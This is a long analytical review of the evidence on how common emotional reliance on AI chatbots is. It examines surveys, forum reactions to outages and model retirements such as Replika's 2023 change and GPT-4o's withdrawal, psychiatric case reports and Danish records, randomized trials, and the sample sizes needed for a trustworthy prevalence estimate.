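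The critics have a strong case because much of the research is weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated the evidence from 22 empirical studies of conversational AI as weaker for 16 and moderate for six, with none higher. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated a few of them higher.

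Other researchers think the similarities to addiction are too close to dismiss. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intense involvement with chatbots as a potential behavioral addiction, like gambling. Some users do crave the conversations, become distressed when cut off or neglect their duties. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* summarizes research on users whose habits were affecting their daily lives. The dispute is over whether these signs indicate a separate condition or a way of coping with loneliness, anxiety or depression. In the study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety and depression. This favors the coping explanation, at least for the kind of dependence the study's scale measures.

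We can count reliant people without settling whether "addiction" is the right word. A woman who drinks to cope with grief still has a drinking problem. A person who depends on a chatbot because he was already depressed can also meet all three conditions for emotional reliance, if the dependence itself causes some harm. The dispute matters more for treatment, because limiting his chatbot use might do little for the depression.

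A similar dispute concerns attachment, which in psychology can mean more than fondness. *Human-AI attachment* sets out three strict tests: an attached person seeks the other out when upset, suffers when separated, and feels safer in the other's presence. A user could feel close to a chatbot without meeting any of these tests.

The AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 participants, has 15 items on emotional closeness, replacing human contact with AI, and moral regard for the AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, argues that a strong bond isn't worrying in itself, since a meaningful bond can support a person's life. It proposes measuring whether people have lasting trouble adapting when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. This would capture "hard to do without" better than measuring emotional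 closeness does, but researchers would still have to show that it predicts harm better than existing scales.

### The precedent of gaming

Researchers had much the same argument about video games. The American Psychiatric Association lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further study, while the World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder as a diagnosis. The association's proposed criteria require five of nine symptoms. Many researchers turned the list into a questionnaire and counted the symptoms. A player who hadn't lost a job or a friend could still reach five by thinking about games a lot, feeling irritable without them, wanting to play more, failing to cut down and playing to escape a bad mood.

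The WHO's definition requires loss of control over gaming and significant impairment, for example in family life, education or work. Studies that apply both definitions to the same players generally find fewer cases under the WHO's.

The size of the drop depends on how many high scorers come to no harm. In the invented example, 80 people had a score of 15 or more, but only 15 of those people were truly reliant. If the other 65 met every condition except harm, an accurate question about harm would reduce the estimated prevalence from 8% to 1.5%. The choice of cut-off would also matter less. Raising it from 15 to 16 reduces the estimate from 8% to 2% without the harm requirement, but only from 1.5% to 0.9% with it.

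Researchers could apply such a requirement to existing data, because several of the scales include items about harm. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, at least 37 of the 74 self-described dependent users gave the lowest possible rating to the statement that using AI chatbots had damaged their relationships, so a count that required such damage would have excluded them. The median rating for losing sleep through excessive use was also the lowest possible.

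## What do outages, online forums and clinical reports add?

People answering a questionnaire have to imagine being without their chatbot. When a service breaks down or a company withdraws a model, users actually lose access, and some of them write about it online. Other users come to the attention of psychiatrists or lawyers. These accounts are good evidence that emotional reliance exists, and they show what it looks like better than a questionnaire score does. But we can't tell from them how common it is, because nobody knows how many users they come from or how many of those users kept quiet.

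### When the chatbot disappears

Suppose two women each talk to Replika for an hour every evening, and one night the app is down. One watches television instead, while the other keeps reopening the app until two in the morning and is too anxious to sleep. Their usage logs looked the same until that night. Distress at losing access is a more direct sign of reliance than frequency of use, because a person who relies on a chatbot finds it hard to do without.

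Distress when a chatbot becomes unavailable doesn't prove reliance, because people can also be upset about an unfinished report, a wasted subscription or the loss of a companion that never harmed them.

The UK AI Security Institute studied outages using posts on the Character.AI forum on Reddit, which has about 2.5 million members. The forum normally gets about 33 posts an hour, but during an outage on 10 June the rate rose to more than 30 times the average. Many posts during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, as well as lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. These posts are unusually close to the definition of emotional reliance, since some of these people reported both difficulty doing without the chatbot and harm.

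But the Institute doesn't report how many posts were of this kind. Thirty times 33 is about 1,000 posts in an hour. Even if a different person wrote each one, those people would be 0.04% of the forum's members, and many of them probably only wanted to know whether the site was down for everyone. But most members weren't trying to use Character.AI in that hour, and some who were badly upset won't have posted. The 0.04% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on reliance.

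In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. The company responded by removing erotic role-play from the app worldwide, without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let existing users go back to the old version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it. To find posts about mental health, the researchers searched for phrases such as "I feel alone". They found 4 such posts before the update and 63 after it, an increase from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

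The 63 posts can suggest a widespread problem or a rare one, depending on the size of the population they are compared with. The table assumes that a different person wrote each post. The forum's membership figure comes from *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), and the number of active users is the company's own claim from July 2023.

| Compared with | Size of group | 63 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Posts after the change | 9,721 | 0.65% |
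| People who posted in January or February | 3,784 | 1.7% |
| Members of the main Replika forum | 60,000 | 0.1% |
| Replika's active users | 2 million | 0.003% |

A search for set phrases also misses people who describe their distress in other words, and it catches some who aren't distressed. De Freitas and colleagues checked a related measure by hand. Of 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that matched the mental-health phrases.

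To separate grief from annoyance, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app (75) as by losing their Replika (75). But they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a brand (47) or any other product in the survey, though less than a pet (75). A survey that measured only disappointment or frustration would miss this difference. The participants came from Replika's official online communities, so they were probably fonder of Replika than most users.

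*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 19 disruptions, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums. It compared the 90 days before each disruption with the two weeks after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as a comparison to account for events that affected everyone. On average, language suggesting anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as the disruption began, and grief-related language became more intense. On several measures, the increase was larger when the company had removed something that users' relationships depended on, such as a particular model or kind of conversation.

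The average probably overstates how people react to a typical change. Do and colleagues included shutdowns automatically but included other changes only if a negative reaction had been documented, so the analysis left out updates that users accepted without complaint. The share of distressed posts on a forum can also rise without anyone feeling worse, if upset people come to post while contented people stay away.

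### GPT-4o's last users

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users loved for its warmth, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Much of the protest took place on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first nine days, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the eight months to March 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers a smaller set of posts from the first 48 hours. All three report how many posts expressed something like attachment.

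| Posts | Number of posts | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, first 48 hours (*The GPT-4o Shock*) | 74 | 78% |
| English, first 48 hours (*The GPT-4o Shock*) | 76 | 38% |
| English, first nine days (Lai) | 1,482 | 27% |
| Any language, eight months, posts giving a reason to keep GPT-4o (Wu) | 22,879 | 37% |
| Any language, eight months, all posts clear enough to classify (Wu) | 57,419 | 15% |

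The last two rows describe the same 8,403 posts, in which people gave trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship as a reason to keep the model. The studies also use different definitions. None of these percentages gives the share of GPT-4o's users who were attached to it, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. A few people also wrote a great deal. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each.

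Lai also found that 13% of posts described practical dependence. Some people, for example, had built their work around the model, and one user called the loss "a huge blow to business". Some of the protesters had therefore lost a tool, and about 6% of posts expressed both kinds of loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which the Replika change provoked more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5 did. That makes sense if a larger share of Replika's users had come for company.

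Unlike most withdrawn products, GPT-4o has a published figure for how many people were still using it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's retirement on 29 January, one reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, converted this to about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. But OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant daily users. If it meant the 900 million weekly users it reported a month later, the figure would be 900,000.

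The 0.1% does set a rough upper limit on how many people still used GPT-4o every day in January 2026 and relied on it in particular. The true number must be lower, because some daily users preferred it for writing fiction or brainstorming. The limit is only rough because a person could rely on the model and still skip a day.

The 0.1% figure doesn't limit how many people might rely on ChatGPT as a whole. Someone who needs to talk to a chatbot every night, but doesn't much care which model answers, would have moved to GPT-5.2 with everyone else and wouldn't be counted. The figure also leaves out people who relied on GPT-4o in August but weren't paying for ChatGPT, because they never got it back. If nearly all the remaining users were subscribers, they should be compared with the roughly 50 million subscribers ChatGPT had in early 2026, and the share of subscribers still choosing GPT-4o would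 be between 0.2% and 1.8%.

The figure can also help us interpret the protest. Even if every account in Wu's study belonged to someone who still chose GPT-4o each day, the 6,270 accounts would be about 6% of 100,000 such users, or less than 1% of 900,000. Most of GPT-4o's last users wrote no public posts under the hashtag that Wu could find. Some may not have minded switching models, and others may have been too ashamed or upset to post.

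### Almost a third of complaints

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dated December 2022 to November 2025. They found that emotional engagement played a part in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5. They compare this with OpenAI's finding that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and consider the gap some evidence of how much this kind of use matters to people.

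The 30.5% covers a single week, 7 to 14 August 2025, when 1,332 posts expressed hatred of a product version, unhappiness about losing GPT-4o, or distress over missing conversations. Dai and colleagues counted 406 of these as emotional. Of those, 164 carried one of the study's two main emotional labels, which cover using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attachment or companionship. The researchers found the other 242 by searching the complaints more closely for themes such as grief or objections to emotional limits on the models.

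Emotional use made up 1.9% of the messages that people sent to ChatGPT and 30.5% of the complaints that people chose to publish. The second share is 16 times the first, but messages and published complaints are different things to count. A comparison within the forum, using only the two main labels, is fairer. Over the three years, 2,253 posts concerned therapy and 2,926 concerned companionship, and 364 of these concerned both. That makes 4,815 separate posts, or 3.5% of the total. Among the complaints, the same two labels applied to 164 of 1,332, or 12.3%.

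By that measure, emotional posts were about three and a half times as common among complaints as on the forum generally. Even this ratio is probably too high, because posts about therapy and companionship had been increasing since GPT-4o's release in May 2024, so their normal share by summer 2025 would have been above the three-year average. Emotional use was overrepresented among the complaints, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

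To get from complaints to users, we would also need to know how much likelier emotionally engaged users are to complain. Very different assumptions produce the same result:

| Emotionally engaged users, as a share of all users | Their likelihood of posting a complaint, compared with other users | Their share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 times as high | 30% |
| 10% | 4 times as high | 31% |
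| 30% | The same | 30% |

A high multiple is plausible for that week, because one of the three kinds of complaint was about losing GPT-4o. Complaints also represent some emotional users better than others. Over the three years, 6.6% of posts only about companionship mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0% of posts only about therapy. So a count of complaints could miss most people who use ChatGPT as a therapist, even if they depend on it just as much.

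Forum posts are better at showing change. Dai and colleagues' method for monitoring the forum would have raised an alert about therapy-related posts on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. The 137,154 posts came from 89,346 people, so a few obsessive posters can't explain the forum's overall trends. But people post about what seems new or upsetting, so an increase in posts could mean that more people were using ChatGPT for support, or that the same number had become more willing to talk about it. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general population.

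Forum posts can also show how people experience reliance. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, includes a group of 85 posts on addiction, overreliance and harm to mental health. One person noticed that they used Character.AI to feel good about themselves and asked, "am I addicted?" Another used to be on the app "like 24 hours a day" and felt almost free of it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarizes an older study of 582 Replika posts from 2017 to 2021, which found patterns of emotional dependence resembling those in dysfunctional human relationships. Such posts can suggest what to ask in a questionnaire, but they can't be used to estimate the percentage of users who are reliant.

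### What psychiatrists and courts see

Clinicians can learn things a forum post leaves out, such as a patient's earlier illnesses and what the family has noticed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who believed online media contained coded messages for him. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He might well have been emotionally reliant on it. But he was already ill when this change came to light, and his withdrawal from other people was one reason for his referral.

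In another case, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that influenced the patient's behaviour and deterioration, not the main cause of the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis. Case reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it did, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient without the chatbot.

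Psychiatrists also see an unrepresentative sample of cases, a problem epidemiologists call referral bias. Suppose 10,000 people in a city are emotionally reliant on chatbots, and 50 of them develop psychosis for whatever reason. Forty of the 50 are admitted to the city's psychiatric hospital. The 9,950 without psychosis sleep badly, neglect their friends and never see a psychiatrist. A doctor at the hospital would meet 40 reliant people, all of them psychotic, and could easily conclude that reliance is rare and usually ends in psychosis.

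The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions. He has since heard from many users and especially from their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Relatives are most likely to write when someone's behaviour frightens them, and a person who lives alone may have nobody to write on their behalf. Østergaard has called for properly documented case reports, interviews and experiments to follow up these messages.

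Lawsuits are an even more selective source. Families usually sue after a death or another catastrophe, and lawyers prefer cases they think they can win. Character.AI decided to bar users under 18 from open-ended chats after intense legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Replika lured people into psychological dependency through misleading claims and manipulative design. Such filings contain one side's allegations, which may never be tested if the case settles. Courts can order companies to hand over chat logs, which might document one person's reliance in far more detail than any survey, but even a large number of lawsuits wouldn't show how many users never sued.

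### The Danish records

Østergaard and two colleagues tried to look beyond individual cases by searching the records of a whole psychiatric service. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had been in contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, which ChatGPT had suggested. Two of the researchers read every note the search found and judged whether it was compatible with a harmful effect on the patient's mental health.

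| | Patients | Share of all 53,974 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention a chatbot | 126 | 0.23% |
| Notes compatible with harm | 38 | 0.07% |
| Harm mainly involves delusions | 11 | 0.02% |
| Harm mainly involves suicidality or self-harm | 6 | 0.01% |
| Harm mainly involves an eating disorder | 5 | 0.01% |

The Danish 0.07% can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years, and it includes harms of every kind.

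The figure is also almost certainly too low, even for these patients. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so a case could enter the records only if the patient or a relative mentioned it, or a clinician happened to ask, and someone then wrote it down. The patients' median age was 27. If only a quarter of them had ever used a chatbot, that would be about 13,500 people, but the notes mention chatbots for only 126 of them, fewer than one in a hundred. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned only Replika or "an AI". Østergaard told NR Times that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", and that part of the increase in such notes over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff.

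Of the 126 patients whose notes do mention a chatbot, 38 (30%) had notes compatible with harm. This is probably far too high an estimate for patients who use chatbots, because a clinician is much more likely to write down that a patient uses ChatGPT when it seems to be part of the problem. The researchers did not claim that chatbots caused the harm in any of the 38 cases.

Even a complete count of such cases wouldn't measure emotional reliance, since a person can use ChatGPT to track calories during an eating disorder, or ask it once about suicide methods, without depending on it for comfort. People can also develop delusions without relying on a chatbot emotionally, although some delusions involve an intense relationship with one. *AI-associated psychosis*, a German overview of the first published cases, identifies three common themes: a spiritual awakening with a sense of mission, contact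 with a conscious or godlike AI, and delusions of love.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also describes less obvious harms that are much closer to reliance. They include compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and an increasingly narrow focus on the chatbot. Clinicians may leave these out of a psychiatric record unless they accompany something more alarming. In the Danish study, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for companionship to ease loneliness. If one of those patients had come to depend on the chatbot and stopped seeing friends, but had told the clinician only that it helped with the loneliness, the researchers would have recorded a benefit.

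## How often does reliance develop, and does it last?

A psychiatric record, a survey and a week of chat logs each describe people at one point in their lives, so they can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots. Researchers have to question the same people more than once to find out whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. They usually need an experiment in which they randomly assign what each person uses to find out whether the chatbot caused the change.

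Even a perfectly accurate survey, if taken only once, wouldn't show how often people become reliant or how long they stay that way. A company that wants to prevent new cases needs to know how often they occur, while a parent whose daughter has just become reliant will care more about how long reliance tends to last.

### Brief episodes and lasting ones

Prevalence depends on both incidence and duration, so many brief episodes, a few lasting ones or a mixture of the two can produce the same prevalence. Three hypothetical chatbots each have 10,000 users, 100 of whom are reliant on any given day. Brief episodes last a month, lasting ones last five years, and no one has more than one episode.

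| | New brief episodes a year | New lasting episodes a year | Reliant today | Reliant at some point this year | Of today's 100, still reliant in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1,200 | 0 | 100 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 600 | 10 | 100 | 710 | 40 |
| Chatbot C | 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 80 |

A survey on any one day would find that 1% of users are reliant on each of the three chatbots. But 13% of chatbot A's users are reliant at some point during the year, compared with only 1.2% of chatbot C's.

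On chatbot B, fewer than 2% of new episodes of reliance are long-lasting, but people having those episodes make up half of the reliant people a survey would find, because a survey can catch a five-year episode over a period 60 times as long as a one-month episode. A study that recruits people who are already reliant will therefore make reliance look longer-lasting than it is for most people who develop it.

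### A month of ChatGPT

The best-known experiment is the trial that MIT and OpenAI ran alongside their study of ChatGPT's voice users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how people talked to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and what they discussed (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked). Of those enrolled, 981 completed the study.

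Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with family and friends from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. The dependence score came from the craving items of the Affective Dependence Scale.

Average scores changed by about a tenth of a point or less. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week, close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers used that score as the starting point, so they would have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

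Averages this small can hide large changes in a few people. A rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone moved by a tenth of a point, or that one person in forty went from the bottom of the scale to the top while nobody else changed.

People who talked to ChatGPT longer had worse results. Participants whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.10 points higher on dependence and 0.04 higher on problematic use than average users. They were also slightly lonelier (0.03) and had less contact with other people (0.05). Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total usage and found that dependence rose and socializing fell in the highest tenths.

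Even the "heavy" users in this trial spent little time with ChatGPT. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Character.AI's chief executive claims its users average 80 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

### What chance did and didn't decide

The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he stops going out and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. He will show up as a heavy user whose social life got worse, even if the chatbot didn't cause the change. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, but that doesn't correct for the breakup, because his were recorded before it happened.

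Phang and colleagues found that less sociable people went on to use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only -0.09, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in use. Longer use was more strongly correlated with a decline in socializing, at -0.22. So people's sociability at the start probably doesn't explain much of the link with heavy use, though events during the month still could. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the links with heavy use as correlations, not causal effects.

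The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that everyone's loneliness might have fallen because of the holidays or the time of year. The trial can therefore compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

Even the comparisons between the assigned groups are less solid than they appear. Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent, both voice groups were less dependent than the text group at the end, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. But the assignment also affected how long people used the chatbot. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive-voice group 6.2, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended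 Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both versions link heavier use to greater dependence.

The results leave out more than 60% of the people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, sent too few messages, returned surveys late or didn't keep to their assigned mode. Many of the missing were probably bored, and so unlikely to be reliant, but others may have dropped out because they were in crisis. If 1% of the 981 finishers became reliant, that would be about ten people. The rate among everyone enrolled would then be 0.4% if none of the other 1,558 became reliant, and 3.5% if 5% of them did. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which makes comparisons between them more trustworthy but doesn't help estimate the overall rate.

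The trial was also too short and too small to count new cases. If 1% of users became reliant each year, we would expect fewer than one new case among 981 people in 28 days.

The study offers limited evidence on whether dependence lasts. People who scored one point higher on dependence after the first week scored about 0.76 points higher at the end of the month. The gap may have shrunk because some of them became less dependent, but it would also shrink if some had filled in the first questionnaire on a bad day. This second effect, called regression to the mean, creates apparent recoveries in any study that measures people twice, and it can also create apparent new cases.

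### A friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute's 33% figure for emotional use comes from a survey that the trial's 2,028 participants filled in beforehand. Far fewer people dropped out than in the ChatGPT trial, and 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end.

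The researchers altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary how much it acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The five versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version, to emotional topics or British politics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

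People who talked to the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when each week's conversations ended. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. Participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, which also occurs in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. Any rise and any fall counted, however small, so about a quarter of participants would have been in this group even if both measures had drifted up or down at random. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people became reliant.

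The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people given a friendlier version than among those given a colder one. It was about 9 points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier version than among those who discussed politics with a colder one. So a chatbot's manner and the topic of conversation can both lead people to want it more while enjoying it less.

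It isn't clear that this push leads to reliance. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, although people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Sadness at parting also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The trial measured nothing after that, so we don't know how long the sadness lasted.

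### Two trials with other comparison groups

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 kept using the internet and AI as usual. After five weeks, attachment had risen by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. By then, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot, and one participant wrote about crying when saying goodbye to it.

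At the end of the study, 15% of both groups had at least one symptom of dependence (13 of the 89 active users and 9 of the 60 people using AI as usual). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Without the comparison group, the 18% rise in withdrawal symptoms among active users might have looked like evidence of growing dependence, but these symptoms also rose by 16% among the people using AI as usual.

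*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a follow-up four weeks after the trial found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. Three weeks may be too short for a relationship to develop, but the result is a reason to hesitate before treating daily use as a sign of dependence.

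### A year later

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can follow users for longer than these trials did, but they can't assign anyone to use a chatbot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who had not, the number who described some kind of companionship with chatbots rose from 173 to 217.

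People often keep using chatbots, at least. But Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the other 743 people kept using Character.AI, mainly because many had left the website through which they were recruited. The share of the original group still using it could be anywhere from 28%, if all 743 had quit, to 91%, if none had. The heaviest users were less likely to answer the second survey. The study also included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year, so it left out anyone who tried it and quickly lost interest.

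People whose engagement stayed high reported slightly lower wellbeing in the follow-up survey and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they measured in-person time only in the follow-up, so people may instead have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of their friends.

Some of the apparent effect of a particular chatbot may also come from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 users of companion chatbots talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot built for the study. Their view of their own companion strongly predicted their view of the new chatbot.

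*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn, examines more directly whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased such use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and both findings could partly reflect other changes in people's lives.

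In each wave, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). The share may have stayed steady because the same people used them all year, or because new users replaced those who stopped.

Two surveys of the same group set limits on incidence. In the study of Chinese adolescents that measured general dependence on AI, the share who were dependent rose from 17.1% to 24.2% over a semester. If the same students answered both times, between about 9% and 29% of those who weren't dependent at the start had become dependent by the second survey. The lower figure assumes that none of the students who were dependent at first recovered, so new cases made up 7.1% of all students. The higher figure assumes that all of them recovered, so every dependent student in the second survey was a new case.

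### Do people drift into it from ordinary tasks?

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional use of AI commonly begins by accident, in the middle of a task. They also argue that it is path-dependent, meaning that a good experience makes people more likely to choose AI again and less likely to turn to other people. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to help with a tense email to a colleague and mention how angry she is. If the reply is kind, she may tell ChatGPT about her next bad day at work before she tells her sister.

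An analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions found that many members hadn't been looking for one. This shows that people can come to AI companionship by accident. But the community consists of people who did become interested in AI companionship, so their stories can't show how many people who ask a chatbot for help with emails later come to treat it as a companion.

Shi and colleagues' main evidence for path dependence comes from the 981-person trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

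| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | -10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything they liked | -5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal | Negligible | Negligible |

Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that a month of personal conversations changes whom people say they would turn to. It is much weaker evidence that people drift from tasks into talking about their feelings. The participants who changed most had been told to have a personal conversation every day, so they hadn't drifted into it. The group whose conversations most resembled ordinary tasks barely changed. The group that could discuss anything is the closest to real life, and its results are consistent with drift, but they don't show whether those participants started with tasks.

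Preferring AI is also different from depending on it. In one version of the trial's results, people assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could discuss anything.

To test whether people keep returning to chatbots, researchers have mostly asked them about their intentions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics for a month rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 7.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who discussed politics. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

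Zhang and colleagues followed actual use and found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for how many had originally come for companionship. That looks like drift toward companionship, but Character.AI is an odd place to look for drift from ordinary tasks, because few people use it for those tasks.

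## What would a trustworthy estimate require?

To find out how many adults in a country are emotionally reliant on chatbots, researchers would have to draw a random sample, talk to some of those people for long enough to judge all three conditions, and talk to them again some months later. Epidemiologists already study psychiatric disorders in much this way. Each large study of chatbot users so far has left out at least one of these steps.

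### How many people to ask

The rarer a condition is, the more people a survey needs. For a simple random sample, this formula gives the number:

people needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the expected prevalence, and the margin is the largest error we will accept. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 out of 100 such surveys would give an estimate within the margin of the true figure. Suppose the true figure is 0.15%, the share of users OpenAI reported, and we want to measure it to within 0.05 percentage points. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.0005², or about 23,000 people.

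A survey the size of Pew's, with 5,119 adults, would include about eight cases on average. By chance it could easily include four or twelve, which would give estimates of 0.08% or 0.23%.

| Expected prevalence | Margin, if we allow an error of one third | People needed | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.05 points | 23,000 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.33 points | 3,400 | 34 |
| 4% | 1.33 points | 830 | 33 |

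The number of cases is nearly the same in every row because a survey needs about 35 to get within a third of the true figure, however many people researchers have to question to find them.

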